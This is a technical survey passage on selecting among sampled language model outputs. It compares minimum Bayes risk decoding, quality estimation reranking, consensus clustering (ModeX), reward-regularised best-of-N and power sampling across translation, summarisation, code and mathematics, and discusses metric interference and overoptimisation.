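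The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. Four candidates need 16 comparisons, including each with itself, while 128 need 16,384 and 512 need 262,144. This used to be the main practical objection to the method, but translation models have since grown, and generating the candidates can now take far longer than comparing them. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) timed the process with up to 512 candidates in *Quit While You're Ahead*. Averaged over three recent models, generating the candidates took 53.5 seconds per source segment, and comparing them with COMET took 1.4 seconds.

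### A guarantee and its conditions

Minimum Bayes risk selection averages over a model's samples, but the aim is a translation that people would find close to their own. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, worked out how much this substitution can cost. Let the ideal translation be the one with the highest average utility against translations by humans, and let the regret be the amount by which the selected translation falls short of that average. With $N$ samples and utilities between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

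$$\text{regret} \le \frac{3\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{36\sqrt{d \log d}}{N} + 2\,W(P_{\text{human}}, P_{\text{model}})$$

The first two terms are sampling error. For large $N$ they shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving them takes about four times as many samples. The last term, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the model's translations are from human ones. More samples don't reduce it, so a model that consistently mistranslates a phrase will still do so however many candidates it generates.

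The proof requires a utility function that compares two texts by representing each as a list of $d$ numbers, multiplying the lists entry by entry, and adding up the results. Some similarity measures work this way, but Ichihara and colleagues note that COMET and MetricX, a learned metric from Google, don't. The proof also assumes that the selected candidate's average is at least as high as the ideal translation's, which is certain only if the ideal translation is among the candidates.

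The bound is also loose. With $d = 768$, a common size for such lists, the middle term alone is about 20 for 128 samples. Regret can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative below about 2,600 samples. It is more useful for showing what kinds of error remain than for predicting their size. In a further result, Ichihara and colleagues allow for errors in the utility function, which add another term that doesn't shrink with $N$.

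### Scoring each translation alone

In quality estimation, a trained model predicts a translation's quality from the source text and the translation, without a reference. Choosing the candidate with the highest predicted quality is best-of-N with a reward model for translation. It needs only $N$ evaluations, and it doesn't penalize an excellent translation for differing from the other candidates.

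Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, tested reranking by quality estimation on passages and whole documents in English and Japanese, using three translation systems. With their best learned quality estimator, the average BLEURT score rose by 2.0 points with two candidates and by 5.1 with 32. For the longest documents, the gain with 32 candidates was only 2.3 points. Many of these estimators accept only 512 tokens at a time, and performance fell quickly once the source text exceeded 256 tokens.

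With one estimator in the study, choosing from more candidates can produce worse translations. The estimator prompts a language model to list a translation's major and minor errors, then adds up the penalties. The model may list a single major error for a nonsensical translation but several errors for a flawed, understandable one. With translations by ALMA-7B, a random candidate averaged 72.6 on COMET. The estimator's choices averaged 72.9 with two candidates but 71.3 with 32. A larger pool probably contains more of the nonsense that the estimator underpenalises.

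Mrozinski and colleagues chose quality estimation partly because earlier studies hadn't clearly shown that minimum Bayes risk selection produces better translations. The two methods are difficult to compare with automatic metrics, because both select translations using metrics closely related to those used for evaluation.

### What human raters found

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024), a paper from Google, directly compared metrics with human ratings. The researchers generated 128 translations of each segment with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a model now long outdated, and selected among them with various metrics. People then rated the selected translations on 400 segments for each of six language pairs.

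MetricX predicts how bad a translation's errors are, so lower scores are better. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, scored 1.58. Minimum Bayes risk selection using MetricX itself lowered the score to 0.656, a drop of 58%. Human raters, however, did not find the translations selected by a single metric better than the greedy ones. Learned metrics overrated translations even when a different learned metric had selected them. When Kovacs and colleagues used several metrics together to select translations, human raters did prefer them to the greedy ones.

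Only one person rated each translation, so small differences between methods could be due to chance or to differences between raters. Selecting with a single metric doesn't always fail either, since several earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen this way. A stronger generator may leave less for selection to improve, as it did in mathematics. But a 58% drop in predicted errors with no visible benefit to readers is hard to explain unless selection favored translations that the metric mistakenly scored too well.

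At first sight, a consensus rule should resist this, because it averages over many comparisons. Some errors do average out, but others don't. Suppose the utility function measures the true similarity $S$ with two kinds of error:

$$U(y, y_j) = S(y, y_j) + b(y) + e(y, y_j)$$

Here $b(y)$ is the amount by which the metric overrates candidate $y$ whatever the other text is, and $e(y, y_j)$ varies from one comparison to the next. The average over all $N$ candidates is

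$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} U(y, y_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S(y, y_j) + b(y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e(y, y_j)$$

If the errors are independent, the last term tends towards zero as $N$ grows, but $b(y)$ does not shrink. A larger pool is also more likely to contain a candidate with a very high $b(y)$. Minimum Bayes risk selection with a learned metric can therefore overoptimise in the same way as best-of-N. A majority vote has no $b(y)$ term, because exact match treats every candidate alike.

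COMET and MetricX are especially likely to have large errors of this kind. According to Ichihara and colleagues, their training covers quality estimation as well as comparison, so part of the score depends on the candidate alone. Combining metrics helps if they overrate different candidates, but it can't remove errors they share, and many metrics have similar designs and share training data.

### Metric interference

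Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call it metric interference when the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it. They generated 20 translations per text with the translation model Tower-v2-7B and used four metrics in turn for minimum Bayes risk selection. The table shows the English-to-Chinese results, where the effects were strongest. The chrF metric measures overlap in short sequences of characters.

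| Selection | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| Consensus by chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 |
| Consensus by BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 |
| Consensus by COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| Consensus by BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Selecting translations by COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points and lowered the other three scores. Selecting by BLEURT likewise raised the BLEURT score and lowered the others. Lower chrF and BLEU scores don't prove that the translations got worse, since a good paraphrase also shares fewer words with the reference. Pombal and colleagues therefore also compared COMET with human scores on a later test set. COMET again rated the translations it had selected more favorably than people did.

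A common precaution is to select translations with one learned metric and evaluate them with another. This can fail because related metrics share errors, so both can show a gain that partly comes from those errors. COMET and BLEURT give conflicting results in this table, but for the other three language directions, selection improved the scores on every learned metric. Pombal and colleagues propose correcting the inflated COMET score by replacing it with a prediction. They train a model to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on many other metrics, using only systems that COMET hasn't influenced. On translations with human ratings from 2024, this ranked systems and individual translations more accurately than existing metrics for most language pairs.

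In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), the organisers of WMT, the main annual machine translation competition, warned that their automatic scores might favour systems that use quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk selection. The official ranking would come from human evaluation.

### Consensus and quality estimation with recent models

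Chen and colleagues ran both methods on the same three generators and two WMT test sets, with 512 candidates per segment. They used COMET as the utility function and CometKiwi, a related metric that needs no reference, as the quality estimator. The table shows two other measures of error, MetricX and penalties from a language model judge. Lower is better for both.

| Generator and test year | MetricX, consensus | MetricX, quality estimation | Judge, consensus | Judge, quality estimation |
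|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 2024 | 5.17 | 4.96 | 7.82 | 7.91 |
| TranslateGemma-12B, 2024 | 3.15 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Hy-MT2-30B, 2024 | 2.92 | 2.98 | 1.79 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2025 | 10.86 | 10.10 | 18.11 | 18.24 |
| TranslateGemma-12B, 2025 | 6.06 | 6.11 | 6.74 | 6.80 |
| Hy-MT2-30B, 2025 | 5.62 | 5.71 | 4.25 | 4.88 |

MetricX scores each method higher in three of the six cases. The judge, which is less closely related to the selecting metrics, scores consensus higher in five, though the gap is substantial only for Hy-MT2, the best of the three generators. Majority voting in mathematics also compared best with learned scorers when the generator was strong, so a similar pattern may hold here. This remains uncertain because Chen and colleagues used no human raters.

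Their experiment also shows how a larger search affects the results. Their method, QUIT, generates eight candidates at a time and stops when the best score has barely changed over several batches. For Hy-MT2 on the 2024 test, one version of QUIT ran about nine times as fast as the full quality-estimation search. The extra candidates in the full search raised the CometKiwi score used for selection from 0.829 to 0.837, but the judge rated the translations worse, with the penalty rising from 2.03 to 2.37. With consensus, the penalty was almost the same for the quick search and the full one, at 1.78 and 1.79. For Qwen3-8B, however, the full quality-estimation search gave better results than the quick one on both test sets.

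### How many candidates a sentence needs

Generating the same number of candidates for every sentence wastes computation on some sentences and may be too few for others. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) generated 1,024 translations of each sentence from English into Spanish, Russian and German, and measured how quality improved as they drew larger samples from this pool. With TowerPlus-2B, a small translation model, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, while the rest were still improving.

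The generator's uncertainty helps predict which sentences will gain most. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues measured how widely the model spread its next-token probabilities while writing a greedy translation. For TowerPlus-2B, this spread had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the total gain from minimum Bayes risk selection and 0.43 with the gain from quality estimation. It was nearly useless for predicting how many candidates a sentence would need, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.00 respectively. A program would do better to decide how many candidates to generate as it runs, based on those it has generated so far.

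The stronger correlation for minimum Bayes risk selection may be partly due to metric interference, because COMET both selected and evaluated those translations. When a sentence's score keeps rising up to 1,024 candidates, it may in some cases be rising only because a larger pool is more likely to contain a translation that COMET overrates.

### Comparing translations in pairs

Because current metrics are weak, some teams have replaced them with large language models. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested possible methods for selecting a translation against human ratings from the previous year's competition. They used about 200 English texts for each of two target languages, Chinese and Russian, with eight translations of each text by different systems, and measured how well each method reproduced the human ranking.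 On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the best metric that scores each translation alone reached 5.2 for Chinese and 8.6 for Russian.

Language models did much better when they compared two translations at a time. A judge based on Gemini 3.5 Flash compared every pair in both orders, or 56 comparisons for eight translations. Each translation gained a point for a win and lost one for a defeat, and the highest total won. This method reached 22.4 for Chinese and 30.6 for Russian. The winner was also the human raters' favourite in 20% of cases for Chinese and 36% for Russian, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

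Like minimum Bayes risk selection, this method compares every pair of translations, so the computation grows with the square of the number of translations. But the judge decides which translation is better instead of measuring how similar they are, so an unusual translation can win. Wu and colleagues did not test minimum Bayes risk selection, so their results don't show which method people would prefer.

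The poor results for single-translation metrics should also be treated with some caution. According to Chen and colleagues, nearly all the top systems in recent WMT competitions have used metrics to choose their outputs or build their training data. Such systems have already filtered out translations that the metrics rate badly, and the metrics overrate some of those that remain. The same metrics might be better at ranking samples from a model that no metric has influenced.

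## Picking the central summary, program or chat answer

Translations of one sentence should all have the same meaning, but summaries of one article can include different facts, and two replies to a chat request may share little except the topic. Summaries and replies can therefore fall into separate groups, and the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others may be a compromise between groups.

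*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) looks for the dominant group of candidates, then returns the most central text in it. It compares the candidates only with each other, so it needs no reward model.

### Splitting the candidates into groups

ModeX measures similarity by shared words and phrases. For two texts, it divides the number of distinct words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. It does the same for two-word and three-word phrases and adds the three results, so the similarity $A_{ij}$ of texts $i$ and $j$ lies between 0 and 3. The method then works as follows:

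1. Give each text a number $f_i$ so that similar texts get similar numbers. The numbers minimise $\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2$, and to rule out giving every text the same number, they must add up to 0 and their squares to 1.
2. Put the texts with negative numbers in one group and the rest in another.
3. Check how separate the groups are. Add up all the similarities between texts in different groups, and divide by the total similarity of the less connected group, counting its links to all the texts. This ratio is the conductance of the split.
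4. If the conductance is below 0.8, keep the group with more texts and return to step 1. If it is 0.8 or more, ignore the split and stop.
5. Return the text with the highest total similarity to the others in the remaining group.

Here are invented similarities for five summaries. The first two cover a court's verdict, the last two cover the protests outside, and the third covers a bit of both.

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
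|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | – | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | – | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | – | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | – | 2.7 |

Plain minimum Bayes risk selection returns summary 3, which has the highest total. ModeX first separates summaries 1, 2 and 3 from summaries 4 and 5. The similarities across the split add up to 2.2, and the smaller group's total is 5.4. Dividing 2.2 by 5.4 gives a conductance of 0.41, and ModeX keeps the first group. It stops there because any further split would isolate a single summary, all of whose links would cross the split, giving a conductance of 1. Within the group, the totals are 2.9, 2.7 and 2.4, and ModeX returns summary 1, which has the highest.

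Choi and Li present ModeX as a generalisation of majority voting, but its repeated splitting can give a different result. Suppose ten candidates form groups of four, three and three, and the two smaller groups resemble each other slightly more than they resemble the largest. The first split then separates the four from the other six, and ModeX keeps the six. It then returns a text from one of the groups of three, whereas a vote would choose the group of four.

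The threshold of 0.8 is also lenient. If 16 texts were all equally similar, there would be no real groups, but a split into eight and eight would have a conductance of only 0.53, so ModeX would discard half the texts. This may do little harm in practice, since a variant of the method still beat a single sample when Choi and Li tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8.

### Results with sixteen candidates

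That variant, ModeX-Lite, compares the unfinished texts every 100 tokens, splits them once into two groups and stops generating the smaller group. Summarising an article this way with 16 candidates took 9.1 seconds, compared with 11.1 for best-of-N and 5.5 for a single summary.

Choi and Li tested both versions on 300 news articles, 164 programming problems and 300 mathematics problems. They generated outputs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but used the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama instead of Llama for programming. For summaries, the table gives ROUGE-1, which scores a summary from 0 to 100 by how many words it shares with a human-written one. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

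| Selector | Summaries, Qwen | Summaries, Llama | Code, Qwen | Code, CodeLlama | Maths, Qwen | Maths, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 32.95 | 33.97 | 69.9 | 18.3 | 71.0 | 38.8 |
| Language model judge | 32.68 | 34.54 | 65.2 | 7.3 | 74.7 | 38.7 |
| ModeX | 34.28 | 35.79 | 75.6 | 32.3 | 78.0 | 49.3 |
| ModeX-Lite | 35.78 | 35.57 | 78.7 | 29.9 | 75.3 | 45.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 33.46 | 35.68 | not given | not given | 82.0 | 63.0 |

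In mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong, best-of-16 beat ModeX by 12 problems out of 300 with Qwen and by 41 with Llama. The scorer was the Qwen team's 7B process reward model, which had also beaten majority voting with a Qwen generator of this size. Choi and Li don't report a plain vote on the final answers, so we can't tell whether comparing whole solutions works better than counting answers. They also don't report plain minimum Bayes risk selection with the same similarity measure, so the benefit of the splitting step is unknown.

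For code, the only outside evaluator was a language model that read all 16 programs and picked the one it judged best. ModeX's picks solved 17 more problems than the judge's with Qwen and 41 more with CodeLlama. But the judge was a weak baseline, because its picks did worse than random ones.

Formatting errors, and not just the quality of the programs, may also have affected the code results. CodeLlama's scores had a standard deviation of 15 points across runs, while chance alone would produce about 3 points on 164 problems. In a further test, Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters averaged only 30% and 28%, far below the smaller model's 70%. If many outputs failed because of their format, as seems plausible, consensus would help by avoiding malformed outputs. This is useful, but it is weak evidence that consensus can recognise a correct program.

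The preprint's comparison of ModeX with selection by perplexity, a measure based on the model's own probabilities, is unusable for Qwen's summaries. The two methods have identical scores on all four metrics, to two decimal places. This would hardly ever happen on 300 articles unless both methods chose nearly all the same summaries, so a copying error is more likely.

### When the selector resembles the test

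On summaries, ModeX-Lite beat best-of-16 by 2.3 ROUGE points with Qwen, while with Llama the three methods were within a quarter of a point of each other. But ModeX selects for shared words, which ROUGE also rewards, so it had an advantage that the reward model behind best-of-16 lacked. This is another case of metric interference, and a higher score may not mean a better summary.

Jinnai and Ariu (2024), in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, saw a similar effect in news summaries. They usually selected summaries with a learned measure of similarity. When they first shortlisted candidates by shared words, the selected summaries scored higher on a version of ROUGE than when the learned measure compared all the candidates. They suspect this happened because shared words are closer to what ROUGE measures.

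An example from *ModeX* shows how word overlap can miss an error. For an article about how far footballers have run in a season, the selected summary correctly gives 210.5 miles for the leading player, George Boyd, while a rejected one gives 215. But the selected summary also appears to say that three Burnley players together ran 2,172.3 miles, which is the total for the whole team. If nobody ran further than Boyd, three players can't have run more than about 632 miles. The figure still raises the summary's ROUGE score because the same number appears in the human-written summary.

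ModeX's similarity measure also has the weakness seen in the translation example. It gives "The shop is closed on Mondays" a similarity of 1.29 to "The shop is open on Mondays", but only 0.67 to "The shop does not open on Mondays". Similarly, two programs that differ in only one word can behave completely differently.

Comparing meanings instead of words doesn't necessarily help. When Choi and Li compared outputs using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, ModeX's accuracy in mathematics with Qwen fell from 78.0% to 70.7%, about the same as a single sample. Solutions to the same problem share a topic, so their embeddings may be nearly identical even when their final numbers differ.

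### Asking a model for the consensus

A language model can also read all the candidates and pick the one that agrees best with the rest, a method called universal self-consistency. This works for any kind of text and can ignore differences in wording. But the model has to read every candidate at once. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) describes such methods as limited in handling open-ended tasks or larger numbers of candidates.

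The judge in the ModeX experiments read its candidates in the same way, but it was told to pick the best one, not the most consistent. Giving it more candidates didn't reliably improve its accuracy. Going from 4 to 16 candidates raised accuracy in mathematics with Qwen from 71.7% to 74.7%, but lowered it on code from 70.1% to 65.2%.

### Building an answer that no sample contains

The consensus can be a new answer rather than one of the candidates. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) break each response into parts and combine the parts that most samples share. For a summary, a program extracts statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", and the method keeps every statement that appears in at least half the samples.

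Building a summary from the statements that appear in at least half of the samples follows the same reasoning as minimum Bayes risk selection. Let the distance between two summaries be the number of statements that appear in only one of them. If a statement appears in a share $p$ of the samples, leaving it out adds $p$ to the average distance and including it adds $1-p$, so including it is at least as good when $p \ge 1/2$. Suppose three summaries contain statements A and B, B and C, and A and C, respectively. Each statement appears in two of the three, so the new summary contains all three statements. Its average distance from the samples is 1, compared with 1.33 for each of the original summaries.

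Tomov and colleagues report that answers built this way consistently beat beam search and other standard methods in question answering, summarising and translation. The method also gives a measure of uncertainty. The correct answer can't be closer to the samples, on average, than the answer chosen to minimise that distance. When the samples disagree widely, even the minimum is large, so they must be far from the correct answer on average. But close agreement doesn't guarantee that the samples are correct, because they can all make the same mistake.

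Combining popular statements can also produce an impossible answer. Suppose one summary of a race has Ann beating Bob and Bob beating Carl, a second has Bob beating Carl and Carl beating Ann, and a third has Carl beating Ann and Ann beating Bob. Each summary is possible, but the combined one has Ann beating Bob, Bob beating Carl and Carl beating Ann, which can't all be true. The majority rule also drops any statement that appears in fewer than half the samples, even if it is true and important.

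### Chat answers

For chat, Jinnai and Ariu compared consensus directly with a reward model. They generated 128 answers to each request in AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions, with a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Plain minimum Bayes risk selection, with sentence embeddings as the utility function, scored below best-of-N. A version that also used the reward model scored above it:

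$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} U(y, y_j)\, R(x, y_j)$$

A candidate scores well under this formula if it resembles other candidates with high rewards. If the utility function were exact match on a final answer, the formula would add up the rewards of the candidates that gave each answer, so it extends reward-weighted voting to texts that never match exactly. A candidate's own reward enters only one of the 128 terms, so a scoring error that affects one answer has little influence, but an error shared by many similar answers can still affect the choice.

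Another reward model, from the open-source project OpenAssistant, scored the results, which makes best-of-N's win over plain consensus harder to interpret. Both reward models were trained to predict human preferences, and they may, for example, both tend to score long answers higher. But Jinnai and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.29 between the same two models' rankings of another Mistral model's answers to everyday instructions, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So selecting answers with a reward model seems to have worked better than using similarity alone, even though that model agreed only weakly with the one scoring the results.

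### A bonus for being close to the other candidates

Jinnai and colleagues combine the two signals in a different way. Their regularised best-of-N keeps each candidate's own reward and adds a bonus for its average similarity to the others:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} \left[ R(x, y) + \frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} U(y, y_j) \right]$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is best-of-N, and with a very large $\beta$ it is minimum Bayes risk selection. The bonus is meant to prevent overoptimisation, since an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model will often be unusual. In the arithmetic example, with exact match on the final answer as the utility, candidate 4 scores $0.81 + \beta/3$ and candidate 2 scores $0.70 + \beta/2$, so candidate 2 scores higher once $\beta$ exceeds 0.66.

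The right $\beta$ depends on the scale and reliability of the rewards. Jinnai and colleagues chose it using 1,000 practice instructions for each task, although as few as 10 would have worked nearly as well. For two of their three reward models, the best values were between 0.05 and 2. For the third, the best value was always 20, the largest they tried, so an even larger one might have worked better.

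With up to 128 candidates per instruction, the regularised rule beat both best-of-N and plain consensus in most of Jinnai and colleagues' tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and general instructions. The judge was again a reward model, Eurus, which had also guided the choice of $\beta$ for the regularised rule, an advantage best-of-N did not have. Jinnai and colleagues say that a human evaluation would be desirable. As in translation, a better score from a learned judge is weak evidence that people would prefer the answers.

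The bonus is most useful when the scorer is poor. The three reward models had only moderate rank correlations with Eurus, between 0.32 and 0.40. The bonus had little or no effect when Jinnai and colleagues paired a scorer with a closely related judge, at a correlation of 0.66. It also made little difference when the scorer was trained on 4,000 of the comparisons used to train its judge.

Rewarding likelihood instead of similarity barely improved on best-of-N. A model assigns separate likelihoods to "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it", even though they mean the same thing. Across the sampled answers, an answer's likelihood had almost no correlation with how close it was to the centre of the group.

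## Selecting by the model's own likelihood

A model calculates the probability of every token as it writes, so a candidate's likelihood is available without extra computation. For chat answers, likelihood poorly predicted which candidate was central. It is more informative in mathematics and programming, but picking the most probable of N candidates, which is the usual method, leaves much of that information unused.

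### Reranking by likelihood

Picking the most probable candidate, called likelihood reranking, favours short texts, as in the arithmetic example. More candidates make this bias worse, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a very short text. With unlimited samples, the method returns the model's most probable text, which in translation was often empty.

Dividing the log-likelihood by length removes the direct advantage of short texts, but it doesn't make it useful to sample more candidates. In *PiCSAR*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both versions with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500. Going from 6 candidates to 32 lowered accuracy from 53.1% to 51.5% when selecting by total log-likelihood, and from 50.7% to 47.1% when selecting by the average per token. This looks like overoptimisation of an imperfect score, in this case the model's own probability.

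In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) compared choosing the most probable of 32 candidates with taking a majority vote among 16. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models on MATH500, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. The vote was more accurate in seven of the nine comparisons and tied in one. Choosing the most probable candidate did no better overall than drawing a single sample at a temperature of 0.25, with each ahead in four comparisons and a tie in the other.

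### Raising the probability of whole texts to a power

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use likelihood differently. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw a text $y$ with probability

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary sampling. With $\alpha = 4$, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the most probable text.

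Power sampling is a form of sharpening that raises the probability of each whole text to a power. It is easy to confuse with lowering the temperature, which raises the probability of each token to a power. Suppose a model writes only two-letter texts, with $p(ab) = 0.45$ and $p(ba) = p(bb) = 0.275$. It starts with a 45% of the time and with b 55% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives a weight of $0.45^2 = 0.2025$ to starting with a and $0.275^2 + 0.275^2 = 0.151$ to starting with b. The model then starts with a 57% of the time, because a leads to the single most probable text. A temperature of one half instead squares the first-letter probabilities, giving weights of 0.2025 for a and $0.55^2 = 0.3025$ for b. The model then starts with b 60% of the time, because the two texts that start with b are more probable together than the one that starts with a.

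Ji and colleagues show exactly how the two are related. Power sampling gives the next token a weight of

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t})^\alpha \, \zeta(x_t), \qquad \zeta(x_t) = \sum_{\text{continuations } z} p(z \mid x_{\leq t})^\alpha$$

Without the factor $\zeta$, this would be low-temperature sampling. The factor is large when a few continuations have most of the probability. Only one continuation follows $a$, so $\zeta = 1$. Two equally probable continuations follow $b$, so $\zeta = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, which reduces the weight of $b$ from 0.3025 to 0.151.

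Their example of a simple sum shows why this might help with reasoning. A model starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60% of the time. Planning leads to the right answer in 95% of cases and guessing in 55%, so overall accuracy is 71%. With $\alpha = 4$, low-temperature sampling plans only 16.5% of the time, because guessing is the more probable first step, and reaches 74% accuracy. Power sampling plans 55% of the time and reaches 86%.

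### Rewriting, then accepting or rejecting

The sum in the definition of $\pi_\alpha$ runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it. Karan and Du get around this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two texts. The sum cancels out of this ratio. Their sampler works as follows:

1. Write the next 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
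3. Accept the new text $x'$ in place of the old text $x$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha \, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha \, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

4. After ten attempts at rewriting, return to step 1, and continue until the text is complete.

Here $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that rewriting $x$ produces $x'$. Including it prevents the sampler from favouring a text merely because rewriting often produces it.

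Karan and Du also rewrite at temperature $1/\alpha$, which simplifies the formula. Let $Z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})^\alpha$, where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is near 1 when one token has almost all the probability and small when many tokens are plausible. A rewritten token has probability $p^\alpha / Z_t$, so the powers of $p$ cancel, leaving

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\prod_t Z_t(x')}{\prod_t Z_t(x)}\right\}$$

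for two texts of the same length, with the products taken over the rewritten positions. The sampler therefore prefers texts along which the next token is easy to predict. In the two-letter example, it always accepts a change from ba or bb to ab, but accepts the reverse change only half the time. This is just enough to turn the 40% chance of starting with a at low temperature into the 57% that power sampling requires.

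Rewriting takes a lot of computation. For a text of $T$ tokens in blocks of $B$, with $M$ attempts per block, the sampler writes about $MT/4B$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On MATH500 that was 8.8 times as many. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the solutions averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary samples. The sampler mostly compares unfinished texts of equal length, so stopping early gains little, which is probably why the solutions did not become shorter.

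### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling at $\alpha = 4$ with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several solutions to each practice problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less so. The practice problems came from MATH. The last column of the table covers AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests, and gives the percentage of answers that a language model judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. The other columns show accuracy.

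| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
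| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ordinary | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

With the Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval and AlpacaEval, without any training. GRPO's weaker results on code are not surprising, because its training covered only mathematics. Power sampling's large lead on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO barely improved this model even on mathematics and made its code worse. Low temperature alone, without any rewriting, also produced most of the gain over ordinary sampling.

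A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026), repeated the comparison with low-temperature sampling for the same three models. Power sampling scored 3.8 to 5.1 points higher on MATH500 and 2.5 to 4.0 points higher on HumanEval, where its lead in the original study was 6.1 to 14.7 points. On GPQA it scored slightly lower for all three models. These scores are averages over eight runs, so they are probably more reliable than the original ones.

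Zhou and colleagues also improved the sampler by cutting where uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. A solution usually depends on a few early decisions, such as which method to use, and a random cut mostly falls after these, where rewriting changes only details. On MATH500, their change raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 73.1% to 79.0%.

### Why reranking falls behind

Likelihood reranking and power sampling both favour probable texts, but reranking has done worse in nearly every comparison. The original power sampler beat the most probable of 32 candidates in all nine of Ji and colleagues' comparisons, even though the sampler generated far fewer tokens. In *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) found that power sampling led reranking by 3 to 14 points on another set of 500 mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues gave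 reranking as many tokens as their improved sampler and ranked candidates by log-likelihood divided by length. Their sampler won all six comparisons against ordinary candidates and five of six against candidates sampled at low temperature.

One probable reason is that reranking must accept or reject a whole candidate, while power sampling can keep a good beginning and rewrite the rest. An ordinary solution of 600 tokens nearly always contains some improbable choices, and even the best of 32 will contain some. With 32 candidates, reranking also can't make any text more than 32 times as probable, a limit that power sampling doesn't have.

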